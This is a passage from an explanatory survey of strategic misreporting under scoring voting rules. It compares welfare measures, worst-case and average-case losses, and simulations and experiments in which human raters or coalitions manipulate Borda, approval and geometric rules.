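All these percentages measure Borda welfare over all five raters. Other measures give different answers for the same ballots:

| Measure | A (Borda, sincere) | B (plurality) | C (Borda, rater 1 misreports) | Does plurality overtake Borda? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Borda welfare, all raters | 76 | 72 | 68 | yes |
| Borda welfare, raters 2–5 only | 75 | 75 | 60 | yes, from a tie |
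| Nash welfare | 75.5 | 67.9 | 64.9 | yes |
| Rawls welfare | 60 | 40 | 40 | no, it draws level |
| Share of first places | 0 | 40 | 20 | no, it was already ahead |

The second row leaves out the manipulator. For raters 2–5 alone, A and B each score 15 out of 20 and C scores 12. Borda's loss is then 15 points instead of 8, because rater 1's gain no longer offsets part of the harm to the others. Borda's lead over plurality also disappears, so even a slight loss would change their order. Leaving the manipulator out makes sense if they are an outsider trying to steer the result, but less sense if they are an ordinary group member affected by the outcome.

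Ianovski and colleagues measure welfare loss across all voters, while Lu and colleagues include only the honest ones. Lu and colleagues also use a different baseline, the outcome if the manipulators cast no ballots, so their measure can show a loss even when nobody lies. Suppose two of three honest voters prefer A to B, and two newcomers join who sincerely prefer B. B now wins three to two, and the original three are worse off by one vote. They lose because they were outvoted, and researchers studying misreporting would want to keep that loss separate.

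Borda welfare is an ordinal measure that counts every step down a ranking as an equal loss. A loss in Borda welfare can be a gain under a cardinal measure, such as utilitarian welfare. Suppose each rater values their first choice at 10, their second at 3, their third at 2, their fourth at 1 and the last two at 0. Average utility is then 2.8 for A, 5.0 for B and 3.6 for C. Rater 1's misreport raises utilitarian welfare under the Borda rule from 2.8 to 3.6, but plurality gives higher welfare both before and after the misreport.

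Demeze, Moyouwou and Pongou (2016), in *The Welfare Economics of Tactical Voting in Democracies*, count how many voters gain and how many lose, which avoids comparing people's utilities. In the five-rater panel, raters 1 and 5 gain from the switch from A to C, and the other three lose. Campbell and Kelly (2014), in *Breadth of loss due to manipulation*, use the largest number of people that a manipulation can harm. With $n$ voters, this number is $(n-1)/2$ for any rule that elects the majority winner whenever there is one and never picks an option if there is another that everyone prefers. With five raters that is two people, so rater 1's misreport under Borda, which harms three, harms more people than any manipulation of such a rule could. Counting people requires very few assumptions, but it treats small and large losses the same.

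### Averages and worst cases

$L(f)$ is an average over panels, whereas much of the theory concerns the worst panel. Misreporting can be harmful by one of these measures and not by the other.

*How Bad is Selfish Voting?* (Brânzei, Caragiannis and colleagues, 2013) studies a process in which voters start with sincere reports, then take turns changing them whenever that gets them a better outcome, until nobody can gain by another change. It compares the sincere winner with the worst final winner, scoring both by the voters' true preferences. Under plurality, the number of voters who truly rank the final winner first is at most one lower than for the sincere winner. This is because only an option tied with the leader or one vote behind can take over, and an option that starts further back never gets that close. Under Borda, the ratio of the two scores can grow in proportion to the number of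 voters. In the paper's example, an option that all but two voters rank last ends up winning.

These results appear to settle the matter in favour of plurality, but they rely on a particular yardstick. Brânzei and colleagues measure each rule by its own score, so they judge plurality by first places and Borda by Borda points. Kavner and Xia (2021), in *Strategic Behavior is Bliss*, kept the plurality process and changed the measure. If the option in place $i$ of a voter's ranking is worth $u_i$ to that voter, then with $n$ voters and $m$ options the worst-case loss in total welfare is at least

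$$(u_2 - u_m)\left(\frac{n}{m} - 2\right).$$

With 100 voters, five options and Borda welfare, this comes to 13.5 percentage points. The loss of "at most one vote" was accurate, but it was a poor measure of how satisfied voters were with the winner.

A rule's own score is also a poor measure for choosing between rules because every rule maximises its own score by definition. Under sincere reports, each rule reaches 100% of its maximum score, so the right side of the condition is zero for every pair of rules, and the comparison depends only on which rule loses least to misreporting. A rule that ignored the ballots and always elected the same option would lose nothing. Researchers therefore need one measure for all rules, though even a common measure can favour one of them, as Borda welfare favours the Borda rule.

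Lu and colleagues also measure welfare by the rule's own score. This is reasonable for Borda, because Borda points closely track total utility when utilities come from certain distributions. The same defence doesn't apply to plurality, whose score ignores everything below first place. Lu and colleagues add that their method works with any other measure of welfare.

In contrast to their worst-case result, Kavner and Xia found that strategic voting under the plurality process raises welfare on average (the expected loss is negative) if every ranking is equally likely. This average still assumes that voters move in the most harmful order. In a follow-up, *Average-Case Analysis of Iterative Voting*, Kavner and Xia (2024) found that whether expected welfare rises or falls depends on how rankings are distributed among voters. They studied a case with three options in which the rankings 1, 2, 3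 and 2, 3, 1 are equally common and all other voters put option 3 first. For large even numbers of voters, strategic voting lowers expected welfare if each of the two common rankings has a share above 40%, and raises it if the share is between a third and 40%. For large odd numbers, it always raises expected welfare. These results hold whenever voters value second place more than third. The total effect stays roughly constant as the electorate grows, so the effect per voter shrinks towards zero. Because the sign of the effect can also change with one additional voter, these results are a weak basis for choosing a rule.

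Worst-case figures also depend on which patterns of misreporting a researcher allows. Bailey and Tovey assume that voters lie only as much as they need to, but they don't require the process to start from sincere reports. In a five-voter version of their construction, three voters rank the options X, Y, Z, two rank them Z, X, Y, and Y loses all ties. Sincere plurality elects X. But if the first three all vote for Y, none of them can safely switch back to X alone, because Y and Z would then tie at two votes each and Z, their last choice, would win. So Y wins although it is nobody's first choice. The process of Brânzei and colleagues never reaches this outcome, because it starts from sincere reports and nobody here can gain by changing theirs. Demeze and colleagues also exclude it, since they consider only outcomes where no group of voters could all do better by changing their votes together,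 and here the three could return to X.

Another problem with ratios is that two rules can have very different ratios even if they always elect the same option. Under plurality, the ratio of the two scores is infinite when the final winner has no first places. Bailey and Tovey point out that a rule giving two points for a first place and one point for any other place always elects the same option as plurality, but its ratio can never exceed 2. They therefore put all scores on a common scale before comparing rules. A difference such as $L(f)$ is less sensitive to how points are assigned, because adding a constant to every score doesn't change it.

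Worst-case losses can't be used in the condition for changing the rule, because a rule's sincere welfare may be lowest on one panel and its loss largest on another. Suppose a rule yields welfare of 70 on one panel and 95 on another when raters are sincere, and misreporting lowers welfare by 0 on the first and 20 on the second. Subtracting the largest loss from the lowest sincere welfare gives 50, but welfare under misreporting is actually 70 on the first panel and 75 on the second. Researchers who want a worst-case comparison have to calculate each rule's lowest welfare under misreporting.

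The best rule also depends on the designer's attitude to risk. Demeze and colleagues calculate what share of voters benefits when strategic voting changes the winner of a three-candidate election with many voters. The share is between one half and two thirds under both plurality and Borda, and anywhere from one third to the whole electorate under antiplurality, which is 2-approval when there are three options. A designer who wants as few people as possible to lose in the worst case would choose plurality, Borda or a rule between them, while one who hopes for the best case would choose antiplurality.

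Which rule has the lowest distortion when everyone reports honestly can also depend on how a worst-case study models voters. In the classical theory, which assumes error-free rankings, plurality has lower distortion than Borda. *Utilitarian Distortion Under Probabilistic Voting* (Alipour and Goyal, 2026) shows that noise reverses this order. With the 1% error rate used earlier, Borda's distortion is at most about 4.7 (the previous bound was 5.5). Plurality's is at least about 9 with 20 options and gets worse as options are added. The voter model therefore determines which rule's lead misreporting could overturn, plurality's without noise or Borda's with it.

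## One strategic rater in a panel of ten: fifteen scoring rules compared

The simulation by Ianovski and colleagues is the most direct test of whether misreporting changes which scoring rule is best. They put one misreporting rater on a panel of honest ones and computed the welfare of the winner under fifteen rules. They correctly concluded that the best rule changes in most cases, but some of these changes affect welfare by several points and others by less than one.

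### The experiment

The fifteen rules belong to four families:

- **Borda:** the full rule, and truncated Borda with k equal to m/2, m/4 and 5.
- **Approval:** k-approval with k equal to m/2, m/4, 5 and 1, the last of which is plurality.
- **Geometric:** three convex rules (p = 2, 1.5 and 1.2) and three concave ones (p = 0.8, 0.65 and 0.5).
- **Nash:** the rule built from logarithms that suits Nash welfare.

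The researchers averaged the winner's welfare over 10,000 generated panels of ten raters for each combination of rule, welfare measure, theoretical preference culture and number of options from 3 to 100. Two further cultures come from real rankings with a fixed number of options, so for those they varied the number of raters from 3 to 100 instead. They ran each setting once with every rater sincere and once with rater 1 submitting the best available misreport.

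Rater 1 knows every other ballot and knows that ties are broken alphabetically, so finding the best false ballot is easy. To elect a particular option, the rater puts it first and ranks the others behind it from weakest to strongest. The rater can try this for each option they prefer to the sincere winner, then keep the ballot that elects the one they like most.

In *Comparing the Manipulability of Approval Voting and Borda*, Teplova and Ianovski prove that if any misreport succeeds, so does one that first lists the options the rater prefers to the winner, from most to least popular with the other raters, and then lists the rest from least to most popular. This ballot favors whichever preferred option is easiest to elect. The simulated rater instead backs the option it likes most among those it can make win, which may be less popular with the other raters and so more harmful.

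Ianovski and colleagues acknowledge that a single voter with perfect information is unrealistic for a national election, but they have small expert panels in mind. A member of a hiring committee can find out how colleagues plan to rank the candidates by asking them, and one dishonest judge can be enough to change the result of a sporting event.

### Nine preference cultures

- **Impartial culture:** all rankings are equally likely.
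- **Euclidean, in one, two and five dimensions:** raters and options are random points on a line, in a square or in a five-dimensional cube, and raters prefer the options closest to them.
- **Mallows, with dispersion 0.8 and 0.5:** every rater has a noisy copy of one common ranking. A ranking that reverses $d$ of its pairs has probability proportional to $\phi^d$, where $\phi$ is the dispersion. At $\phi = 0$ everyone agrees, and $\phi = 1$ gives impartial culture.
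- **Mixed Mallows:** there are two common rankings, drawn at random for each panel. Each rater follows one or the other with equal probability and a dispersion of 0.5.
- **Sushi:** a mixture of Mallows models that Lu and Boutilier fitted to 5,000 people's rankings of ten types of sushi.
- **Skating:** each simulated rater copies a randomly chosen judge from a real skating event with 30 options. Judges usually agree so closely that the researchers picked the event with the most disagreement.

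Such cultures differ in how closely they resemble real preferences. *Guide to Numerical Experiments on Elections in Computational Social Choice* (2024) compares the popular ones with real data sets and describes some as more appealing than others.

### The best rule before and after

The first row of the table below lists the rule that suits each measure when everyone is sincere. The Nash rule matches its measure exactly if there are more options than raters, because there is then at least one option that no rater ranks last, and any such option outscores every option that some rater ranks last.

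The other rows give the best rules after one misreport, with ten raters and more than ten options:

| Culture | Borda welfare | Rawls welfare | Nash welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| *All sincere, any culture* | *Borda* | *Geometric 1/2, approximately* | *Nash rule* |
| Impartial | Borda below 25 options, then (m/2)-Borda | Geometric 1/2; (m/2)-approval at 100 | Nash rule below 40, then Borda or (m/2)-approval |
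| Euclidean, 1 dimension | Borda below 12, then (m/2)-approval | (m/2)-approval | (m/2)-approval |
| Euclidean, 2 dimensions | Borda below 12, then (m/2)-approval | (m/2)-approval | (m/2)-approval |
| Euclidean, 5 dimensions | (m/2)-Borda; (m/4)-approval above 95 | (m/2)-approval | (m/2)-approval below 40, then (m/2)-Borda |
| Mallows 0.8 | Geometric 1.2 | Borda below 25, (m/4)-approval from 25 to 65, then geometric 1.2 | Nash rule below 15, then geometric 1.2 |
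| Mallows 0.5 | Any convex geometric rule, or plurality | 5-approval | Geometric 2 or plurality |
| Mixed Mallows | (m/2)-Borda; (m/4)-approval above 30 | (m/4)-approval | 5-approval below 20, (m/4)-approval above 20, (m/2)-Borda above 80 |

Some cells give two rules for the same number of options because Ianovski and colleagues also list rules that are almost as good as the best but much simpler. In their summary, the best rule with a manipulator is never the best rule without one, except in impartial culture or with few options. With 50 options, adding a manipulator changes the best rule in 20 of the 21 combinations of culture and measure, all except Rawls welfare in impartial culture. With 11 options, it changes the best rule in 15 of the 21.

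These counts give a ten-point change the same weight as a change of a tenth of a point. The paper plots welfare as curves and doesn't report the gaps as numbers, but their approximate size can be worked out for some settings.

Under the Borda rule, one misreporting rater among $n$ lowers Borda welfare by less than $100/n$ points, which is less than 10 points on a panel of ten and less than 1 on a panel of 100. To make another option win, the rater can at most put it first and the old winner last. Because the rater already preferred the new option, this changes the gap between the two by less than $m-1$ points, the full range of one ballot. The new winner was therefore less than $m-1$ points behind on the sincere ballots, which is less than $100/n$ points of welfare. A rule that starts more than 10 points behind Borda can't overtake it on a panel of ten unless misreporting makes that rule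 better.

### Impartial culture

Manipulation had a fairly mild effect on welfare under impartial culture, which researchers often treat as the worst case because it produces many close contests. Most rules lost some welfare, but the rules designed for each welfare measure mostly stayed at or near the top on that measure.

The concave rules and the Nash rule lost the most, because they give one rater something close to a veto. Under the geometric rule with p = 1/2 and 30 options, a first place is worth almost exactly one point, and any place in the top 20 is worth at least 0.999. Last place is worth nothing, second-last 0.5 and third-last 0.75. An option that all ten raters put in their top 20 therefore finishes within 0.01 points of the maximum, and so do all its serious rivals. A rival loses a whole point if one rater falsely ranks it last. By filling the bottom of the ballot with the strongest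 rivals, one rater can knock out as many as seven of them.

Under the Nash rule, if there are more options than raters, any rater can veto any one option by ranking it last.

Convex rules take this power away. At p = 2, fifth place earns only a sixteenth of the score for first place, so a rater who moves an option from fifth to last barely lowers its score. The convex geometric rules therefore lost very little welfare, but their welfare was already low because they ignore most of each ranking.

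Plurality is the most extreme case of this, and it was one of the few rules whose welfare consistently rose when one rater misreported. With ten raters and 100 options, all ten have different favourites in about 63% of panels. If everyone votes sincerely, the winner is then whichever favourite comes first in the alphabet. A strategic rater can instead vote for the option they like best among the other nine raters' favourites, which then wins with two votes. This raises the strategic rater's own satisfaction from about 50% to about 90%. The other nine raters are neither better nor worse off on average, since the winner is still the favourite of one of them and a random option to the rest. Kavner and Xia found a similar average gain for plurality when voters take turns changing their votes. Even with this gain, plurality had the lowest welfare of all the rules in impartial culture.

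The same kind of reasoning gives rough figures for the other rules. Under impartial culture, the Borda welfare of an option is the average of ten random numbers between 0 and 100, and the best of 100 such averages is about 73. One false Borda ballot brings about nine of the 100 options within reach, and the rater picks their favourite among these. Their satisfaction rises to about 90, while that of the honest raters drops from 73 to about 67. These are estimates, not results of the simulation, and they treat the options as independent of each other:

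| Measure | Rule | All sincere | One misreport |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borda welfare | Borda | 73 | 69–70 |
| Borda welfare | (m/2)-Borda | 71 | 69–70 |
| Borda welfare | Plurality | 56–57 | 58–59 |
| Rawls welfare | Geometric 1/2 | 40 | 26 |
| Rawls welfare | Borda | 30 | 24 |

In the simulation, (m/2)-Borda replaces Borda as the best rule above 25 options, but the two end up less than a point apart. That gap is too small for an estimate of this kind to distinguish them, and a group that kept full Borda would hardly notice the difference. Plurality stays more than ten points behind both.

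The geometric rule loses about a third of its Rawls welfare and still beats Borda, a result that agrees with the simulation. The loss doesn't change the choice of rule, but it cuts the geometric rule's lead over Borda from ten points to about two, so a culture slightly less favourable to the geometric rule could reverse the order.

Short ballots did badly. 5-approval and 5-Borda are convenient because raters only need to pick their top five, but both rules behave increasingly like plurality as the number of options grows. Asking raters for the top half of the options worked much better.

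### Spatial preferences

In the Euclidean cultures, options near the centre are reasonably close to everybody and do well on all three welfare measures. A good rule therefore has to elect a central option and keep one rater from moving the result far from it. (m/2)-approval did this best. Central options appear in the top half of most ballots, so a misreporting rater can do little except choose which of them wins.

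Suppose many options fill the interval from 0 to 1 and the raters are spread evenly along it. An option at distance $d$ from the middle then has a Borda welfare of $62.5 - 150d^2$, and a share $0.75 - d$ of the raters place it in their top half. An option loses about one approval in ten for each tenth of the line it is from the middle, and a false ballot can change the gap between two options by only one approval. One rater can therefore pull the winner about 0.11 away from the middle, which lowers Borda welfare by about 2 points.

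Under the Borda rule, one ballot's scores span ten points of Borda welfare, and the welfare curve is flat near the middle. One rater can therefore move the winner by about 0.26, which lowers welfare by about 10 points. Raters near the middle have no reason to move it that far. The honest raters lose an average of between 6 and 7 points under Borda and between 1 and 2 under (m/2)-approval, taken over the misreporting rater's possible positions. If the misreporting rater's own gain is counted, the panel as a whole loses about 3 points under Borda and roughly nothing under (m/2)-approval.

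Both rules elect the middle option when this panel is sincere, so almost all of the difference between them comes from misreporting. The change is therefore more substantial than the one in impartial culture. Real panels of ten are less evenly spread, which gives Borda some lead when raters are sincere. In the simulation, (m/2)-approval made up that lead when there were about 12 or more options, in both one and two dimensions.

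The concave rules lost so much in these cultures that they were never the best choice for the measures they suit. In two and five dimensions, even plain Borda beat them on Rawls and Nash welfare, and in most cases only (m/2)-approval did better than Borda. The number of dimensions also mattered, and in five dimensions (m/2)-Borda gave the highest Borda welfare for most numbers of options, while (m/4)-approval beat (m/2)-approval on that measure.

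### A noisy common ranking

The Mallows model assumes that there is one right answer and each rater sees it with some noise. Under this model, convex rules gave the best Borda welfare at both dispersions, and above 15 options they also gave the best Nash welfare. For Rawls welfare, 5-approval was best at a dispersion of 0.5, and at 0.8 a convex rule came first only above 65 options. These results do not fully support the statement in Ianovski and colleagues' discussion that convex rules are best on all three measures at once.

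Convex rules have an advantage because they make the top option's lead larger relative to what one ballot can change. With a dispersion of 0.5 and 100 options, the top option in the common ranking has an average place of 2 on the raters' ballots, and the next has an average place of about 2.67. Under Borda, nine honest raters give the top option a lead of 6 points, which one rater can easily overturn because a single ballot can put two options up to 99 points apart. Under the geometric rule with p = 2, the same nine ballots give a lead worth about 1.7 first places, which is too large for one ballot to reverse.

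The best steepness for the rule depends on the noise. At a dispersion of 0.5, about half the raters put the top option first and a quarter put the next one first, so plurality usually picks the top option. At 0.8 the shares are 20% and 16%, so among nine raters the top option leads by less than half a vote on average. Plurality then often picks the wrong option, and the less steep geometric rule with p = 1.2 does better.

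The welfare at stake shrinks quickly as options are added. One place in the ranking is worth 10 points of Borda welfare with 11 options and only about 1 point with 100. Under Borda with 100 options and a dispersion of 0.5, the misreporting rater can nearly dictate the winner. Even with full control, the rater would usually pick one of the top few options in the common ranking. On average, the honest raters would place that option only about three quarters of a place below the top one, so they would lose less than one point. At a dispersion of 0.8, the same calculation gives a loss of just under three points. Switching from Borda to a convex rule therefore gains little Borda welfare when there are many options, even though it removes nearly all of the misreporting rater's power.

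Ianovski and colleagues explain the shrinking effect differently. They argue that with more options the raters become likely to agree on the winner, so nobody has a reason to misreport. The formula for the Mallows model doesn't support this. The chance that a rater puts the top option first is

$$\frac{1}{1 + \phi + \phi^2 + \dots + \phi^{m-1}},$$

which falls slightly as options are added. At a dispersion of 0.5 it levels off at one half, so all ten raters put the top option first in only about one panel in a thousand. Disagreement at the top persists, but it costs less because each place is a smaller share of the ranking.

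Boehmer, Faliszewski and Kraiczy (2024), in *Properties of the Mallows Model Depending on the Number of Alternatives*, warn about using the model this way, with a fixed dispersion, because rankings then become more similar to the common one as the number of options grows. By their formula, a rater at a dispersion of 0.5 disagrees with the common ranking on 16% of pairs when there are 10 options and on 2% when there are 100. Each option added in this model is worse than all the others, whereas a new option in real life could be of any quality. Boehmer and colleagues found that real rankings fit a normalised version better, in which the expected share of reversed pairs stays constant as options are added. The points in the Mallows rows of the table where one rule takes over from another therefore depend partly on the model, and could be different with the normalised version.

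### Two camps

The mixed Mallows culture reverses the result for convex rules. The two common rankings are drawn at random, so one camp's favourite lands on average in the middle of the other camp's ranking. If the panel splits evenly, such an option has a Borda welfare of about 75. With 100 options, there is usually a compromise near the top of both rankings, with a welfare of about 94. Convex rules tend to elect a camp's favourite rather than the compromise, and their resistance to misreporting can't make up for such a large loss of welfare.

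Concave rules and the Nash rule can find the compromise when everyone is sincere, but one strategic rater can then block it. The best rules after a misreport were (m/2)-Borda and (m/4)-approval, which reward options in the upper part of both rankings and give a rater less room to bury a rival. A single Mallows ranking and a mixture of two therefore lead to opposite advice about convex rules, even with the same noise around each ranking. A designer would need to know whether the raters form one group or several before choosing a steep rule.

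### Sushi and skating

The sushi culture is also a mixture, but it behaved like a single common ranking. As the number of raters grew, every rule converged on fatty tuna. Borda, the convex geometric rules and the truncated rules converged quickly, plurality and the most concave rules converged slowly, and the Nash rule converged last. Misreporting made a noticeable difference only under the Nash rule and the highly concave rules, where one rater could effectively veto a type of sushi.

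*Probabilistic preference learning with the Mallows rank model* (2014) helps explain why the mixture behaves this way. It divides the people in the same data set into six clusters. Fatty tuna comes first in the typical ranking of four clusters, second in a fifth, and eighth in the remaining one. People with that last taste have good reason to rank it lower than they honestly would if the rule lets them.

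The simulated raters may differ from the real sushi eaters, though. *Capturing Variation and Uncertainty in Human Judgment* (2013) reports that the Mallows model systematically overestimates the share of people who prefer one type of sushi to another for some pairs and underestimates it for others. A mixture of several Mallows models can fit the data more closely than a single one but may keep some of these errors.

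In the skating culture, one clearly best option maximises all three welfare measures, and every reasonable rule elects it when the judges are sincere. The rules therefore start out tied, and any difference after a misreport depends only on how well each one resists a single judge. Plurality resisted best. The convex geometric rules were vulnerable on very small panels but mostly safe with about ten or more judges. Borda needed about 50, though with that many judges its loss is always below 2 points of Borda welfare.

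The concave rules never became safe, even with 100 raters. Under the geometric rule with p = 1/2 and 30 options, one strategic rater on a panel of 100 can still eliminate up to four rivals of an option that everyone puts in their top 20. Adding honest raters helps only slowly because each gives almost the same score to every well-liked option.

### Which changes matter

For Borda welfare, the change in the best rule is partly an effect of the measure itself. Borda always starts in first place on this measure, so any rule that overtakes it counts as a change, even if that rule elects nearly the same options and wins by a tiny margin. This appears to happen in impartial culture, where (m/2)-Borda replaces Borda. The gaps are also small in the Mallows cultures with many options.

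Some of the smallest gaps could be due to chance. If welfare has a standard deviation of about 10 points across panels, an average over 10,000 panels has a standard error of 0.1 points. Two rules tested on separate panels would then need to differ by about 0.3 points for their ranking to mean much.

The changes in Rawls and Nash welfare are harder to dismiss, because the rules that suit these measures also give a single rater the most power. Outside impartial culture, a group that wants to protect its least satisfied member usually does better with (m/2)-approval, (m/4)-approval or Borda than with a rule designed for that purpose. If the group doesn't know its preference culture, Borda and (m/2)-Borda are reasonable choices. Borda was rarely the best rule after a misreport, but it usually did fairly well.

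Teplova and Ianovski show that for any two k-approval rules, each can be manipulated by a rater in some panels where the other can't. The same holds for truncated Borda rules, except in certain cases with only two raters. Which rule is safer therefore depends on how often each kind of panel occurs, which a preference culture specifies.

The experiment leaves several questions open. Only one rater misreports and the others never respond, so it doesn't show whether several manipulators would reinforce each other or cancel out. Rater 1 has full information and can therefore avoid every misreport that would backfire. Each panel elects only one winner. None of the three welfare measures reflects how strongly people feel, and all three count the manipulator's own satisfaction, which makes up a tenth of Borda welfare on a panel of ten.

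The best of the fifteen rules may not be the best possible scoring rule. *Optimizing Voting Rules for Social Welfare and Beyond* (Armstrong, Kabra and Mattei, 2026) presents software that searches for the scoring vector with the highest welfare on a given set of panels. Users can choose utilitarian, egalitarian or Nash welfare, or supply another target. The software scores the winner on the ballots as given and doesn't model a misreporting rater. Adding such a rater to the search would show whether some vector between Borda and (m/2)-approval beats both.

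## Losses when manipulators know little about the other raters

The strategic rater in the panel of ten could see every other ballot before voting, but real manipulators usually have to guess. Lu and colleagues worked out the best strategy for a group of manipulators who know only roughly how others are likely to vote, and how much honest voters lose as a result. In their tests of the Borda rule, the average loss never exceeded about 4% of the winner's score, even when the manipulators usually succeeded.

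### A coalition that has to guess

The model has $n$ sincere voters and a coalition of $c$ manipulators who all want the same option, $d$, to win. The manipulators don't know the sincere voters' rankings, only a probability distribution over them. This distribution might come from polls or past elections. The manipulators choose the $c$ ballots that give $d$ the best chance of winning. Full knowledge is the special case in which the distribution assigns probability 1 to one set of rankings.

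Lu and colleagues solved a few simple cases analytically. Under k-approval in impartial culture, every manipulator should approve $d$, and the coalition should spread its remaining approvals evenly over the other options, because it can't tell which rival will be the strongest. Nearly the same strategy is best under Borda with three options.

Ballots like these are weaker than well-informed ones. Under Borda with six options, a manipulator who knows that A is $d$'s main rival can rank $d$ first and A last, which gains $d$ five points on A. A manipulator who treats all rivals alike gives each of them two points on average, so $d$ gains three points on A. With many options, the uninformed ballot is about half as effective as the informed one.

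For harder cases, they used a computer search:

1. Draw several hundred sets of sincere rankings from the coalition's distribution, and add up each option's points in each set.
2. Discard the sets where the coalition can't affect whether $d$ wins.
3. Decide how many of the coalition's ballots put each option in each place, with $d$ always first.
4. Count the sets in which $d$ now wins outright, and find the decision in step 3 that makes this count as high as possible.

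The search is NP-hard, which means that no known method solves every large case quickly, but this difficulty offers little protection in practice. On a real election data set, the search took an average of 29 seconds with 100 sincere voters and less than half a second with 200 or more.

### A ceiling on the loss

With welfare measured by the sincere voters' own points for the winner, Lu and colleagues prove that under any scoring rule the expected loss is at most

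$$c\,\big[(s_1-s_m)\,P_d+(s_2-s_m)\,P_o\big].$$

Here $P_d$ is the probability that the coalition turns a defeat for $d$ into a win, and $P_o$ is the probability that it accidentally changes the winner to a third option.

The reasoning is the same as for a single misreporting rater under Borda. The coalition's ballots can help $d$ gain at most $c(s_1-s_m)$ points on the sincere winner, so $d$ can't have trailed by more than that. For a third option, the limit is $c(s_2-s_m)$ because no manipulator ranks it first.

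This proof does not depend on what the manipulators know, so the limit on the loss per success also applies to a coalition that has seen every ballot. With ten manipulators and six options under Borda, the sincere voters can lose at most 50 points per success. If there are 100 sincere voters, that maximum is 10 points of Borda welfare, ten times the limit for a single misreporting rater.

The loss is larger in the worst case and can come arbitrarily close to $cM$, where $M$ is the sum of the points on one ballot. This requires a fully informed coalition and a rule that gives almost all its points to first place. Among the sincere voters, $c$ people rank A first and scatter $d$ evenly over the lower places. Half of the others rank A first and $d$ second, and the other half do the reverse, so A's entire lead comes from the first $c$ people. The coalition cancels that lead by ranking $d$ first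 and A last. Under pure plurality this would only produce a tie, which $d$ loses in this model, so the rule must give a tiny extra score to second place.

### Dublin West and the Mallows tests

To find out what happens on average, Lu and colleagues used ballots from the Dublin West constituency in Ireland's 2002 election. Nine candidates stood, and 3,800 of the 29,989 ballots ranked all of them. The researchers fitted a mixture of three Mallows models to 3,000 ballots to represent what manipulators could learn from intensive polling. A coalition of ten used this model to choose its Borda ballots, which the researchers then tested on random panels of 100 to 1,000 voters drawn from the complete rankings.

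The coalition often succeeded when it backed one of the two candidates that the model ranked highest, but much less often when it backed the fifth-ranked candidate. The average loss peaked at just over 3% of the sincere winner's score, when the coalition backed the second-ranked candidate against 100 sincere voters, and fell rapidly as the number of sincere voters grew. One weakness of the test is that only about one voter in eight ranked every candidate, and these voters may not be typical.

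A second set of tests used Mallows models with six options and again ten manipulators, who this time knew the exact model. Each cell below gives the coalition's success rate, followed by the average loss as a percentage of the sincere winner's score:

| Dispersion | Option backed | 100 sincere voters | 200 | 500 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 | second | 46%, 3.2% | 6%, 0.21% | 0%, 0% |
| 0.8 | first | 19%, 0.55% | 9%, 0.17% | 1%, under 0.01% |
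| 0.8 | second | 68%, 4.0% | 41%, 1.4% | 8%, 0.13% |
| 0.8 | third | 41%, 0.96% | 7%, 0.08% | 0%, under 0.01% |
| 1 (impartial culture) | any | 46%, 1.9% | 34%, 0.71% | 17%, 0.15% |

A success counts only if $d$ would have lost without the coalition, so the rate is low for the first option, which usually wins anyway.

The losses in the row for the third option look too small. With 100 voters, that option trails the first by about 50 points on average, so when manipulators get it elected in 41% of panels, the sincere voters should lose at least 3%, not 1%. Even a 3% loss would be smaller than the 4.0% loss for the second option.

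### Why success is likely and the harm small

Manipulators can most easily push through options that the sincere voters already like well. At a dispersion of 0.8, the average sincere voter gives the top option in the common ranking 3.13 Borda points and the next one 2.88. Among 100 voters, the second option trails by about 25 points, and ten manipulators can close a gap of up to 50 points.

With 500 voters, the second option trails by about 125 points on average. The coalition can then succeed only in panels where chance has brought that option within 50 points of the winner, or about 3% of the winner's score. In larger panels, the coalition succeeds less often and the group loses less each time it does. The loss per success, calculated by dividing the average loss by the success rate, is about 6% with 100 sincere voters and less than 2% with 500.

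However, the coalition stays at ten people throughout these tests, and the small losses in the larger panels depend on manipulators being a small share of the raters. If the coalition grew with the panel, staying at 10% of the sincere voters, it could close a gap of up to half a point per sincere voter. That is twice the average gap between the top two options at a dispersion of 0.8. In a very large panel, the coalition would almost always succeed, and the loss would rise from 4% to about 8%.

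Under impartial culture, by contrast, no option has a built-in lead, so the gaps between totals come from chance and grow only with the square root of the number of voters, $n$. *A Smooth Transition from Powerlessness to Absolute Power* (Mossel, Procaccia and Rácz, 2012) studies coalitions of $k\sqrt n$ voters under a broad class of rules that includes scoring rules. In large electorates, the probability that such a coalition can change the result rises smoothly from zero to one as $k$ grows.

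For smaller coalitions, *The Impact of a Coalition* (2022) cites Arkadii Slinko's result that if a coalition grows no faster than $n^{\alpha}$, with $\alpha$ below one half, its chance of success shrinks at least as fast as $1/n^{0.5-\alpha}$. For a coalition of fixed size this is $1/\sqrt n$, a slow decline. Lu and colleagues' ten manipulators still succeeded 17% of the time against 500 voters, even though ten is well below the square root of 500, which is about 22.

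When the number of sincere voters rises from 100 to 500 under impartial culture, the success rate drops to a little over a third of its starting value, while the loss drops to about a thirteenth. A designer who looks only at the success rate will therefore underestimate how much adding honest raters protects welfare.

Lu and colleagues simulated only Borda, so their results can't show whether another rule would be better. In these tests, a rule that trails Borda by more than 4% under sincere reports could overtake it only if misreporting raised that rule's own welfare, but a rule that trails by half a percent might overtake it without such a gain. Pritchard and Wilson, in *Asymptotics of the minimum manipulating coalition size for positional voting rules*, warn against guessing from small examples, because they find that scoring rules resist coalitions quite differently with five or more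 options than with three or four.

The tests also leave out a fully informed coalition, so they can't separate the effect of ignorance from that of being outnumbered. The measured loss also includes the effect of being outvoted, since ten honest supporters of the second option who ranked the leader second would already close ten points of the gap.

### How often people misreport

All of these calculations assume that manipulators use every opportunity they have. Kube and Puppe (2009), in *(When and how) do voters try to manipulate?*, tested this assumption in a laboratory with 144 participants, mostly students. Participants voted in groups of three, using Borda to give four options 4, 3, 2 and 1 points, and each earned money according to which option won. Voter 1 knew the preferences of the other two, who knew only their own.

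The true rankings were a, b, c, d for voter 1, then b, a, c, d for voter 2 and c, b, a, d for voter 3. Kube and Puppe give the first two rows of this table as their example:

| Voter 1's report | a | b | c | d | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a, b, c, d (sincere) | 9 | 10 | 8 | 3 | b |
| a, d, c, b | 9 | 8 | 8 | 5 | a |
| b, a, c, d | 8 | 11 | 8 | 3 | b |

Voter 1 could therefore make their favourite win by ranking b lower than they sincerely would. Only 11.1% of voters in this position cast a ballot that would have worked against sincere opponents, and 16.7% did in a second version with different payoffs. When voter 1 could also see the other two ballots before voting, the rates rose to 50% and 52.4% of the cases where a profitable misreport existed.

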